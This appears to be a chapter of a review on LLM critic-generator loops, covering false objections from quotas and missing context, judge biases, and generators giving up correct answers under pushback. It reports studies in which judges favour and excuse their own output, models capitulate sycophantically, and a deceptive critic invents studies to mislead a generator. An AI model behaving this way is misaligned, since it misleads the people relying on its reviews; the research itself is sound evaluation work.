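Requiring a set number of objections is a stronger form of the same pressure. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) tested prompting methods at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling manufacturer. In one method, a version of GPT-5 drafted a software project plan and then criticised it as a "pedantic quality auditor". The prompt told it to "identify exactly 3 potential inaccuracies, vague statements, or missed requirements". A final prompt told it to correct all the flaws listed in the critique.

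The fixed number had a purpose, which was to stop the model from returning an empty critique. Lenient critics are a real problem, as the developer of Anthropic's harness found. But a quota forces the critic to report a set number of problems whatever the state of the work. If a draft has $k$ real faults and $k$ is below 3, then at least $3-k$ of the objections must be false, repeated or too trivial to count, so

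$$\text{precision} \le \frac{k}{3}$$

If a critic must raise exactly three objections and the draft has only one fault, at most one objection can be right. If the draft has no faults, all three are wrong, however capable the critic is. The quota can also leave faults unreported, because a draft with ten faults still gets only three objections.

The wording of the two prompts adds to the risk. The critic has to list "potential" problems, but the revision prompt describes them as flaws and requires the model to correct every one, including any guesses the critic made to fill its quota.

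Freeman and colleagues ran the method ten times on the same task, and GPT-5, as judge, preferred the revised plan every time. They didn't count how many of the model's objections were right. They point out that the model had nothing outside its own output to check against, and that it may have found three stylistic issues instead of three real ones. The study shows that people use quotas in practice. The case that quotas force false objections rests on the arithmetic, and no one has yet measured how often critics invent a serious fault to meet the quota.

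Repeated checks can have a similar effect without any quota. Suppose a critic examines a correct piece of work in $n$ separate steps and wrongly objects to each step with probability $p$. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false objection is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a critic wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will object to at least one step in 34% of correct 8-step solutions. Similarly, five independent critics that each object to 10% of correct work will together object to 41% of it. Real critics tend to share mistakes, so the combined rate will usually be lower, but it can't be lower than the rate of the critic that objects most often.

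Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, suggested this explanation for a pattern in their results. They asked models to look for mistakes in step-by-step solutions to simple problems, using three methods. The model gave a single answer for the whole solution, gave a yes or no for each step, or reasoned in writing about each step. The more text a method made the model produce, the less often it recognised error-free solutions.

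Reviewing a large change file by file, or a report claim by claim, may help the critic find real errors, but each extra check is another opportunity for a false objection. Even if the critic rarely objects to a correct claim, almost every correct report can still come back with a complaint.

### Missing context and old knowledge

A critic may treat correct work as unsupported when it lacks the context to verify it. For example, a critic that is shown only the changed lines of a program may warn that a value could be empty, even though the calling function has already checked it. The objection would be reasonable if those lines were the whole program.

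*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to check geometry derivations written by a much smaller model. The critic had a text description of each problem but no diagram. It had to label each derivation as supported, refuted or uncertain and name the first invalid step. About 12% of the refutations depended on facts that the text did not fully settle, such as the order of points along an arc. A diagram might have shown that the disputed step was right.

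The prompt told GPT-5.4 it could answer "uncertain" when the description was insufficient. It gave that answer for only 2 of the 390 derivations, although about 45 of its 376 refutations involved facts the text did not specify.

Specialised data creates the same difficulty. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a building-control record that contains only a component's code, CHW-V-01, and the number 100. A critic with that record alone has no basis for accepting a report that a valve is open too far. A fuller version of the record identifies the component as a chilled-water valve, the number as a percentage and the normal range as 20–80%, so the critic can quickly check the report's claim.

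Wrong context can do similar damage, as when the chemistry verifier compared experimental values with a database of computed ones.

A critic can lack context because the work it reviews concerns events after its training data ended. If a report said that Yue and Qu used GPT-5.4 in July 2026, a critic whose training data ended in early 2025 might object that no model of that name exists. It could make the same mistake about a function that a software library added last month. The absence of something from the training data is evidence against its existence only if the data cover the relevant period and would probably have mentioned it.

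Jin and Chen's reasons for false rejection don't include outdated training data, and their experiment would be unlikely to reveal the problem because short Python exercises rarely depend on recent events. How often this causes false rejections is therefore unknown, and it probably varies a great deal with the subject. Old training data matters little when a critic reviews sorting algorithms, but it could make a critic wrong about the central facts of a report on current AI models. Giving the critic today's date and access to search is an obvious precaution.

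### Is checking easier than doing?

Critics are appealing largely because checking an answer seems easier than finding it. For some problems, it is. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but a critic with a calculator can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication and has no reason to reject it.

The advantage depends on having a quick test, which many tasks lack. Even if a program succeeds on a hundred inputs, it may still have a bug that another input would reveal. In geometry, Yue and Qu tried to test proposed answers by substituting them into the equations that came with each problem. This didn't work for 569 of 570 problems, because those equations don't determine the answer until someone has worked through the geometry.

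Early experiments found that models were poor at checking work. In 2023, Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically and doing multi-step arithmetic. They asked models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% of its answers correct. People with no special expertise had little trouble. On the four tasks that people annotated, their agreement was at least 0.979, where 1 is perfect. Having GPT-4 write out its reasoning about each step, instead of giving one-word checks, raised its score on one task from 65% to 91% but lowered it on another from 68% to 10%.

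The models did much better when the researchers told them where the mistake was. They could then repair wrong answers on all five tasks with little harm to right ones. This suggested that self-correction was limited by the models' ability to find errors rather than their ability to correct them.

Those models are long out of date, and the results for 2026 models don't settle whether the same is true now. The chemistry study isn't a fair comparison, because the verifier supplied the correct values. In the geometry study, human reviewers examined 20 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and agreed with all of them, but didn't test whether it had named the right step, which GPT-4 could not do.

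Yue and Qu also compared producing a right answer with recognising one. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each of 441 hard problems 16 times and reached the right answer at least once on 68.9% of them. A second copy of the model, trained to judge answers, then scored the attempts. A vote among the attempts, weighted by these scores, picked the right answer on only 38.0% of the problems.

The scores did help. A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time on average, and an unweighted vote 33.6% of the time. But when the number of attempts doubled from 8 to 16, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the accuracy of the weighted vote rose by 0.1 points. For this pair of models, producing a right answer at least once in 16 tries was easier than picking it out afterwards. A stronger judge might do better, so the result is a counterexample to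 the general claim, not a measure of what current critics can do.

A critic that sees the reasoning as well as the answer has more to check, but it may judge whether the reasoning is sound instead of whether the answer is right. GPT-5.4 refuted 181 of 195 derivations that had reached the right number. Its objections may still have been correct, since a derivation can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Human reviewers agreed with all eight refutations that they checked, and the common faults included relations that the small model had invented and theorems it had used without establishing their conditions. In an example from Tyen and colleagues, a model sorting four words leaves one out in its fourth step and then restores it in the final list. A critic would be right to object to that step but wrong to object to the list.

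GPT-5.4's refutations are useful to someone who needs a valid proof but almost useless to someone who needs only the final answer, because the critic refuted 93% of the derivations with right answers and 100% of those with wrong ones.

A critic that sees only the answer and has no easy way to test it has to solve the problem again. Yue and Qu also tested this case. They gave GPT-5.4 a problem and one proposed number, with no derivation, and asked whether the number was right. When it refuted an answer with high confidence, it was correct 78.4% of the time, so slightly more than one in five of these refutations rejected a right answer. GPT-5.4-mini's high-confidence refutations were correct 80.4% of the time on a different set of answers. The sets aren't comparable, but nothing suggests that the larger model's confidence was more trustworthy.

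The critic was least accurate on the problems the generator solved least often. Across 125 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer got the better verdict in 85, the two tied in 26, and the wrong answer did better in 14. But on problems where the right answer had appeared only once in the generator's 16 attempts, it won just 35.3% of the comparisons, and the critic favoured the wrong answer more often. On such problems, the critic's verdict is little more than another attempt at a solution, and the problem is still hard to solve.

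GPT-5.4's confident refutations would also be right less than 78.4% of the time if the generator were better. The pairing implies that half of the answers it judged were wrong. On that assumption, only about 29% of its confident refutations would be right for a generator with 90% accuracy.

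## When is an objection only a preference?

A critic can object that a program returns the wrong total, which is a question of fact, or that a function has a bad name, which may be a question of taste. It can raise both objections in the same confident tone. A generator that acts on every comment will make unnecessary changes.

Take the earlier function `sum(n)`, which adds the numbers from 1 to N, and suppose the critic writes, "This function should have a different name." That sounds like about the most trivial comment a reviewer could make. Whether it is trivial depends on the reason, which the critic hasn't given. Here is the same comment with four different reasons:

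| Kind of objection | The comment, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Violated requirement | "The task asks for a function called `sum_to_n`. The tests import that name, so they all fail." |
| Real risk outside the stated requirements | "Further down, this file calls `sum(prices)` and expects Python's built-in function. That call now reaches this one and crashes." |
| Breach of an agreed convention | "The team's style guide forbids reusing the names of built-in functions." |
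| Personal preference | "`total` would read better." |

In all four comments, the critic asks the generator to rename `sum` to `total`, but for different reasons. If the task specified the name `total`, the tests fail without the change. If the file relies on the built-in `sum`, the program crashes in a place the task never mentioned. If the name violates the style guide, nothing breaks, but the team has already settled the question. The generator is free to keep the name only if the critic simply prefers `total`.

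### Three questions to ask

To tell these apart, ask which requirement the work breaks, who is affected, and what observable result would change.

If the critic can quote a requirement, anyone can check the work against it. If it can't quote one but can name somebody who would get a different result, it has found a possible risk. In the example, a person adding up prices gets an error message instead of a total. If no result would change but the team has a written rule, the objection concerns a convention, and a linter (a program that checks code against style rules) can often settle it. If the critic can't point to a requirement, a changed result or a written rule, its objection is a preference, however firmly worded.

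An objection can be more than a preference even if it isn't based on a stated requirement. For example, few task descriptions include the requirement that the program must not delete the user's files. But fixing a risk outside the task may go beyond what the person who assigned it wanted, so whether to fix it is often their decision rather than the generator's.

The hardest distinction is between a risk and a preference. A critic can always construct a user who passes a strange value to a function, so the person affected should be real, or at least likely. Readability objections are even harder to classify, because a confusing function can delay the next programmer by an hour without changing any output today. The critic can at least specify what a reader would misunderstand. "Someone will expect `sum` to accept a list" is much easier to assess than "this is unclear".

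Experienced people disagree about these cases too. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three expert developers labeled 60 comments from a review agent that ran on GPT-5.2, separating comments that identified a known bug from other useful suggestions. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

The same benchmark leaves stylistic preferences out of its list of defects because they are subjective, but counts a constructive style suggestion as useful. A tool can therefore score well on usefulness while finding few bugs. For example, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Style suggestions don't account for the whole gap, since a useful comment can also report a real defect that the benchmark hadn't recorded.

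### How a preference comes to look like a defect

The critic's instructions often help make a preference look like a requirement. If they ask whether a report has "quality" or "clarity", the critic has to supply its own standard. The critic then writes that the report "fails the clarity criterion", even though it decided for itself what clarity meant.

Numerical scores do the same when nobody has defined the numbers. Suppose the critic gives a report 3 out of 5 for clarity, and the pipeline requires a 4 and an explanation for any lower score. The critic then has to find a reason for the missing point.

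People need definitions as well. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* examined an earlier dataset in which developers had scored short descriptions of Java code from 1 to 5. The raters' agreement on how well a description covered the code was only about 0.2. The study then collected new ratings, with written guidelines for what each score meant. For understandability, a 4 meant that the text was easy to read but might require some specialist knowledge. Agreement on coverage in the new ratings was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The raters and the descriptions were different too, so the guidelines may not explain the whole improvement.

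A critic can also label a preference "critical". The label comes from the same model as the objection, so it adds no independent evidence. The evaluator in Anthropic's harness made the opposite mistake by dismissing real problems as minor. A defined severity scale is safer. If "critical" means that a user loses data or can't finish the task, someone can check whether that would happen.

### What model judges tend to like

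A model may favour certain kinds of text even when its instructions are clear. Most experiments on this use models that compare or grade answers, so they are only indirect evidence about critics that write objections.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (with headings, bullet points and so on) and one in plain prose. Other pairs set an answer against a padded version about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other:

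| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The models may prefer markdown because it is easier to read. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the models chose it 73–97% of the time on the same pairs, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate. The check was small, but the gap is wide. A critic with the same preference might report that a clear paragraph "lacks structure", then approve it once the generator breaks it into bullet points.

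The evidence on length is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, which is practically zero. Llama 3.3 70B's correlation was 0.0011, though it had strongly favoured padded answers in Soumik's test.

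Soumik padded an answer while trying to keep its content the same, whereas Norman and colleagues used existing pairs of answers that differed in quality as well as length. A judge might prefer padding when nothing else separates two answers but ignore length when one is clearly better. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of grading instructions, so their result may not hold with other instructions.

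Models may also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade their own and each other's output against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. For code, each criterion was whether it passed a particular test. The researchers counted how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met.

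On the code tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to excuse a failure in its own work as one in the work of unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the criteria correctly, so the mistakes behind its large ratio were fairly rare. On a test of simple writing instructions, such as "no commas", most ratios were close to 1, and only two were clearly higher.

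These ratios measure missed errors. They show that a critic may be too lenient with a generator of its own kind, but not that it rejects correct work by other models because the style is unfamiliar.

Some of a judge's apparent self-preference is really uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments with an added control, replacing the judge's own answer with a wrong answer from a different model. If the judge favours the replacement as often as its own answer, authorship can't explain the preference. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

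Later work by Pombal and colleagues included a different check, which compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, but it was zero in the easiest. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

Hiding the author's name is unlikely to stop models from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the bias fell by about 8%.

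### How many objections are really about taste?

In Jin and Chen's 2026 experiment, models judged whether code met its specification. Complaints about readability and speed, together with six other small categories, made up 12.8% of the reasons for false rejections, so taste was not the main cause.

The experiment may understate how often critics object on grounds of taste, because the prompts asked only whether the code met the requirement. The longest prompt also told the models to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints (notes on what kind of value a function accepts). Some preferences may have been counted as added requirements, but even if all the added requirements were preferences, the total share of preferences would be at most about 27%.

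Open-ended review gives a critic far more room to comment on style. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments that the coding agents Copilot, Cursor and Codex had left on 341 open-source Python projects. They used Llama 3.1 70B to sort the comments by subject, after checking its labels against their own on a sample of 100. About 56% of the comments concerned matters such as documentation, naming, layout and alternative approaches, while about 43% concerned faults in how the code worked.

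That split mostly reflects Copilot, which wrote 83% of the comments. Among the comments that developers resolved, 88% of those from Cursor and Codex reported missing or incorrect functionality, compared with 18% of Copilot's. A team that wants fewer comments on style may therefore be able to reduce them by changing tools or instructions.

A comment on naming or documentation isn't necessarily a preference either, as the `sum` example shows. Developers evidently found many of these comments acceptable, since they resolved 74% of them, compared with 67% of comments on functional faults. But resolving a comment is weak evidence that it mattered. A developer may mark it as resolved just to clear the page, and renaming a variable usually takes less effort than repairing logic.

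Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment anyway. The most common reason for not acting, in 112 discussions, was that the code was intentionally written that way. In another 67, the agent's comment was incorrect. The reason was the developers' own preferences in only 11 discussions, and in 11 more they dismissed the comment as having little value.

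In one of the preference cases, the agent objected that the code didn't handle a missing value. The developers replied that they had discussed this and wanted the program to raise an error. The team had in effect agreed on a convention that the agent had no information about.

Open arguments over taste therefore seem uncommon, but these discussions can't show how often people ignore a nitpick without replying. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments received any reply.

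### When taste is part of the task

If someone has asked for an attractive web page or a readable essay, a critic that reports only demonstrable faults will miss much of what they care about. The page can meet every functional requirement and still look dull, and the essay can be accurate but tiring to read.

The best way to make such criticism fair is to write down the standards of taste behind it. The developer of Anthropic's harness replaced "Is this design beautiful?" with criteria based on stated design principles and gave the evaluator scored examples. The originality criterion listed purple gradients over white cards as a sign of generic AI design. Once both agents have that criterion, a critic that objects to a purple gradient is applying an agreed convention rather than just its own preference.

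A drawback of written criteria is that the critic enforces the taste of whoever wrote them. If the criteria penalize purple gradients, a client who likes them would get objections that follow the criteria but are wrong for that client.

The developer also found that phrases in the criteria such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look, even though the criteria rewarded originality. The generator had the same criteria in its prompt, so the phrase may have influenced it directly rather than through the critic. The developer sometimes preferred a middle version to the final one, so further criticism didn't always bring the design closer to the taste the critic was supposed to represent.

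A judge can still favor its own output when it grades against written criteria. Pombal and colleagues tested for this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria written by people. After they adjusted for how strict each judge was overall, GPT-5's score for its own answers was about 4 points higher, out of 100, than the score from a majority vote of five other models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. A team that wants a critic to grade tone should therefore compare the critic's verdicts with those of the people who will read the work.

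### Why reviewers mark some comments as optional

Human reviewers also have preferences, and sharing them can be useful. The established solution is to distinguish blocking comments, which the author must deal with before the change goes in, from optional ones.

Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests the labels "Nit" for a minor point, "Optional" for an idea that may be good but isn't required, and "FYI" for something to think about in future. Without labels, authors may take every comment as mandatory. In Google's review tool, comments are mandatory by default. According to *Critique*, from Google's open-source project Abseil, a new comment starts as unresolved, so the author has to address it. Reviewers can add a comment as already resolved if it is only optional or informational. Abseil explains elsewhere that the author can't commit the change until all comments are resolved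 and the change has approval.

"Nit" can mean that a review comment is minor or that it expresses a preference. Google uses it for something that the author technically should do but that won't have much impact. In *Code Reviews Comments*, a developer's notes on labelling, a nitpick is a trivial request based on preference. A misspelled word in a required message is minor but still violates a requirement, and a request to rewrite a working module in another style is only a preference even though it would take a lot of work. If a critic reports only "low" or "high" severity, the reader can't tell whether an objection is based on a requirement or a preference.

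A generator that receives an unlabelled list of comments may treat them all as mandatory. The pipeline can prevent this by sending only blocking objections back for revision and saving the rest for a person to read. This reduces unnecessary edits to correct work and lets the loop end when no blocking objections remain, even though the critic could probably suggest another improvement.

This protection fails if the critic mislabels an objection, because a real bug marked "Nit" would never reach the generator. It is safer to judge an objection by its content than by its label. "`total` would read better" can go on the optional list, but a comment that `sum(prices)` now crashes needs checking before the work goes out.

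## What happens when the generator acts on a wrong objection?

A false objection does damage only if the generator changes something because of it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite review its own answers to 100 olympiad maths problems, and it rejected 18 correct answers. When told to revise them, the model repeated its answer in 15 cases and changed it in 3. Each problem has only one correct number, so all three new answers were wrong. On problems like these, the damage depends on how often the generator goes along with a false objection.

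### From objection to error

Suppose a shop's program calculates the average price in a basket, and the code that calls this function has already stopped if the basket is empty:

```python
def average(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

A critic that sees only these two lines objects that the program will crash on an empty basket. That is false, because an empty basket never gets this far. The generator complies anyway:

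```python
def average(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

The generator has added handling for a case that the earlier check already rules out. Every real basket gives the same result as before, so the tests still pass. But if somebody later removes that check by mistake, the new lines will hide the problem, because the program will report an average price of 0 instead of stopping with an error.

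The generator can also break other code. While editing the function, it might round the average to whole pounds, which would make a discount that another function calculates from that average slightly wrong. Nobody is likely to check the discount, because nobody objected to it.

When the generator acts on a wrong objection to a report, it usually weakens a true claim until the reader learns nothing from it. For example, a critic might wrongly call this sentence overconfident: "GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers." The generator may then replace it with "Some research suggests that self-review may not always improve accuracy." The new sentence is true, so a count of errors would not rise, but it leaves out the model, the test and the size of the effect.

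Most experiments measure only the simplest kind of harm, in which the generator replaces a right answer with a wrong one, because a program can score it.

### Self-review in 2023 and now

In 2023, several research groups had reported large gains from asking a model to review its answer and try again. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains and then removed one feature of the set-up. The program had been comparing each answer with the true one and ending the loop as soon as they matched. These are the accuracies with and without that help, on the GSM8K maths problems and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

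| Model and test | First answer | True answer ends the loop | No true answer, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If the loop always stops at a right answer, right answers never change, so the score can't fall. The score would rise even if the model replaced its wrong answers with random guesses. The gains showed little about the model's ability to judge its own work, because the program checked whether each answer was right.

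Without access to the correct answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When its final answer was different, it had more often replaced a right answer than corrected a wrong one. Most of the collapse in accuracy on CommonSenseQA came in the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

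The prompt's wording strongly affected the weakest model, Llama-2. Its GSM8K score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round when it was told to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was told to verify the answer and explain.

Tanveer's 2026 experiment is roughly comparable, and its result is more favorable to self-review. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected nine wrong answers and made three right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy from 52% to 58%. A gain that small could be due to chance. Gemini also had 48 errors to correct, while GPT-4 had only nine in its 200 GSM8K answers, so the newer result doesn't show that self-review has become safe for a generator that is usually right.

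Good criticism also did little to keep the damage low. The model objected to 35% of its correct answers but then mostly ignored those objections. If it had acted on all 18 of them and everything else had stayed the same, its accuracy would have been 43%, well below its initial accuracy.

A critic from a different family, gpt-oss-20b, did better on the same answers. It rejected only one correct answer, led to 12 repairs and no damage, and raised accuracy to 64%. (About 16% of its reviews were unreadable, and the pipeline counted those as approvals, so it may have looked a little more restrained than it was.)

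Not all newer models behave like Gemini. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on GSM8K problems and reports that some models gave up right answers more often than they fixed wrong ones, even when told to rethink carefully.

### A challenge with no reason attached

An objection can make a model's answers less accurate even if it gives no evidence. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, answered questions from seven classification tasks. A simulated user then challenged each answer without saying why it might be wrong. Over 67,640 conversations, on average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

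Asking a model "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. Replying "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by about 23, as did claiming that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. A critic's objection is usually closer to the last two replies, since it asserts that something is wrong instead of asking.

Every model lost accuracy, even though each was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed about 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, but 88% of its initial answers were right, so it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

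Results for newer models are mixed. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, February 2026) challenged four leading models' answers to 200 reasoning and maths questions. Some models abandoned correct answers under pressure while others resisted strongly, and their initial accuracy didn't fully explain the difference. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers after a bare "Are you sure?", while more compliant models abandoned none. The paper argues that stronger models are more vulnerable, but 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

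Small models still give in to pushback very easily. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen and a Llama model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases after pushback. When they started out wrong, they switched to the right answer only 12.5% and 14% of the time. At those rates, pushback would improve accuracy only for a model that was initially right on less than about 24% of questions. Plain doubt worked better than an emotional appeal on Qwen and worse on Llama, so a prompt that keeps one generator from switching its answer may not work on another.

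A challenge is more persuasive when it includes an alternative. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's claim that an answer is wrong from the replacement the user proposes, and found that for short factual answers the replacement accounted for almost all of the effect. Challenges without a replacement still made some right answers wrong but didn't correct wrong ones. A critic that suggests a specific fix is therefore more useful when it is right, but probably also more dangerous when it is wrong.

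### Invented evidence and real evidence

Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, tested generator-critic pairs directly. The critic objected to every answer, right or wrong. In one version it gave no reason. In another it made up studies and statistics, and in a third it used leading questions and other rhetoric. The generator had instructions to assess the feedback critically and to revise only when warranted. These are the accuracies on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, after one round:

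| Feedback | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 97.6% |
| Bare claim that the answer looks wrong | 76.0% | about 93% |
| Invented studies and statistics | 54.6% | 95.4% |
| Persuasive doubt | 63.6% | 91.3% |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. o4-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers, held up far better than GPT-4o. Persuasive doubt still lowered its accuracy from 91.3% to 77.5% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reading.

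A critic that objects to everything is a worst case, but it occasionally helps. The weakest generator, Gemma 3 12B, rose from 32.6% to 36.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the critic cast persuasive doubt on its answers. It had so many wrong answers that random pressure to change them could raise its score. The critic also always objected and used made-up arguments in 39 other comparisons, each testing one of five generators on one of four tests, and the generator lost accuracy in every one.

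A more capable critic did more damage when it was wrong, because better writing makes a false objection harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when it acted as its own critic and invented evidence, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 was the critic inventing evidence.

Critics were most persuasive when they quoted real sources. Ming and colleagues collected questions for which a web-searching agent could repeatedly find published evidence for an answer other than the official one. When the critic quoted that evidence, accuracy fell by more than 50% for most of the stronger models, with o4-mini the exception.

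Some of those changes may not have been mistakes, though. One question asks which of four products can be made using petroleum. The official answer is plastic bottles, but the critic cites a refinery that turns crude oil into a material used to make aluminium cans, which gives the generator a good reason to change its answer. The best reply would be that both answers are defensible, but the generators gave several answers or flagged the ambiguity in only 8–27% of cases when the researchers told them they could.

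Newer models show the same weakness when they get bad instructions before starting work. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 step-by-step plans for tasks in maths, coding, web search and tool use. Misleading plans lowered scores in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. The largest drop was Gemini's in maths, from 76.7% to 33.3%. In coding, the drops were only 3 to 13 points. Scores on three of the four task sets move in steps of one-thirtieth (about 3.3 points), so the smallest drops may reflect a change on a single task.

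These plans weren't criticism of finished work, so the numbers don't apply to a critic's objections. But when a plan began well and then turned misleading, the models usually did worse than if the plan had ended there. A generator may likewise trust a critic's later objections too much if the first few were right, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Why generators give way

Part of the explanation is that developers train chatbots to produce answers people rate highly, and people sometimes rate a polite concession above a correct answer. Saadat and Nemzer describe a 2023 study by Anthropic researchers in which human raters and the automated models that stand in for them sometimes preferred agreeable wrong answers. Training towards those preferences made the chatbots less truthful. A critic's message usually reaches the generator in the same form as a user's, so the generator's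 tendency to give way to users probably extends to critics.

A generator that gives up a correct answer may be responding more to the critic's verdict than to its argument. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* also tested critiques of a model's reasoning. When models abandoned right answers after those critiques, the paper attributes it to a sentence telling the model that it had previously been wrong. Without that sentence, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 gave up a correct answer. A simple way to apply this in a pipeline is to pass on the specific objection without the word "REJECT".

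The generator's instructions often make the problem worse. If the prompt says "address all feedback", a generator that leaves correct work alone has disobeyed. Freeman and colleagues tested a three-flaw quota that forces the critic to object and the generator to comply.

Many pipelines also give the generator no way to decline. If the only thing it can send back is a revised file, and the loop continues until the critic approves, then refusing a false objection just brings the same objection round again. Permission to refuse is not enough by itself, as GPT-4o's results with Ming and colleagues show, but without it even a generator that has correctly spotted a false objection has nowhere to say so. (A written reply, and who should judge it, is a matter for the rules on disagreement.)

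### Generators that dismiss valid objections

A generator that ignored every objection would never act on a false one, but it would make the critic pointless. In Tanveer's self-review test, the model correctly rejected 41 wrong answers, but only 9 of those rejections led to a right answer. The model repeated the same wrong answer in 9 cases and gave a different wrong answer in 23.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured both failures on the same multiple-choice questions. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one. When its first answer was wrong, the user suggested the right one. Some of the results, mostly for models from 2024 and 2025:

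| Model | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% |

A test of how a generator responds to criticism needs to include both valid and false objections. SmolLM3 accepted every correction and every piece of wrong advice, so it would look perfect in a test that used only valid objections. GPT-4o-mini would look just as good in a test that used only false ones. Gemma 3 4B did worse than either, since it followed wrong advice more often than right advice.

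GPT-4o does far better in this table than in Ming and colleagues' tests, where critics argued their case. The users in Nee and colleagues' tests only named an option or expressed an opinion. The questions also differed, so these rates reflect the kind of objection as much as the model.

Training a generator to resist bad advice can make it resist good advice as well. Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on problems paired with misleading plans and correct solutions. On a 2026 maths competition, misleading plans lowered the model's score by 20 points before this training and by 6.7 points after it. But good plans, which had raised the score by 13.3 points before the training, lowered it by 3.3 points afterwards. The training examples contained no good plans, so the model could succeed on them by ignoring every plan. Further training that rewarded only correct final answers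 restored about half of the benefit from good plans, but misleading plans then lowered the score by 16.7 points.

### Damage from repeated edits

Even when an objection is sound, the generator can damage a document by rewriting it in response. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this damage using pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and then a fresh session merges the files back into one ledger in date order. Ten such pairs make 20 edits, and a program tailored to each type of document compares the result with the original.

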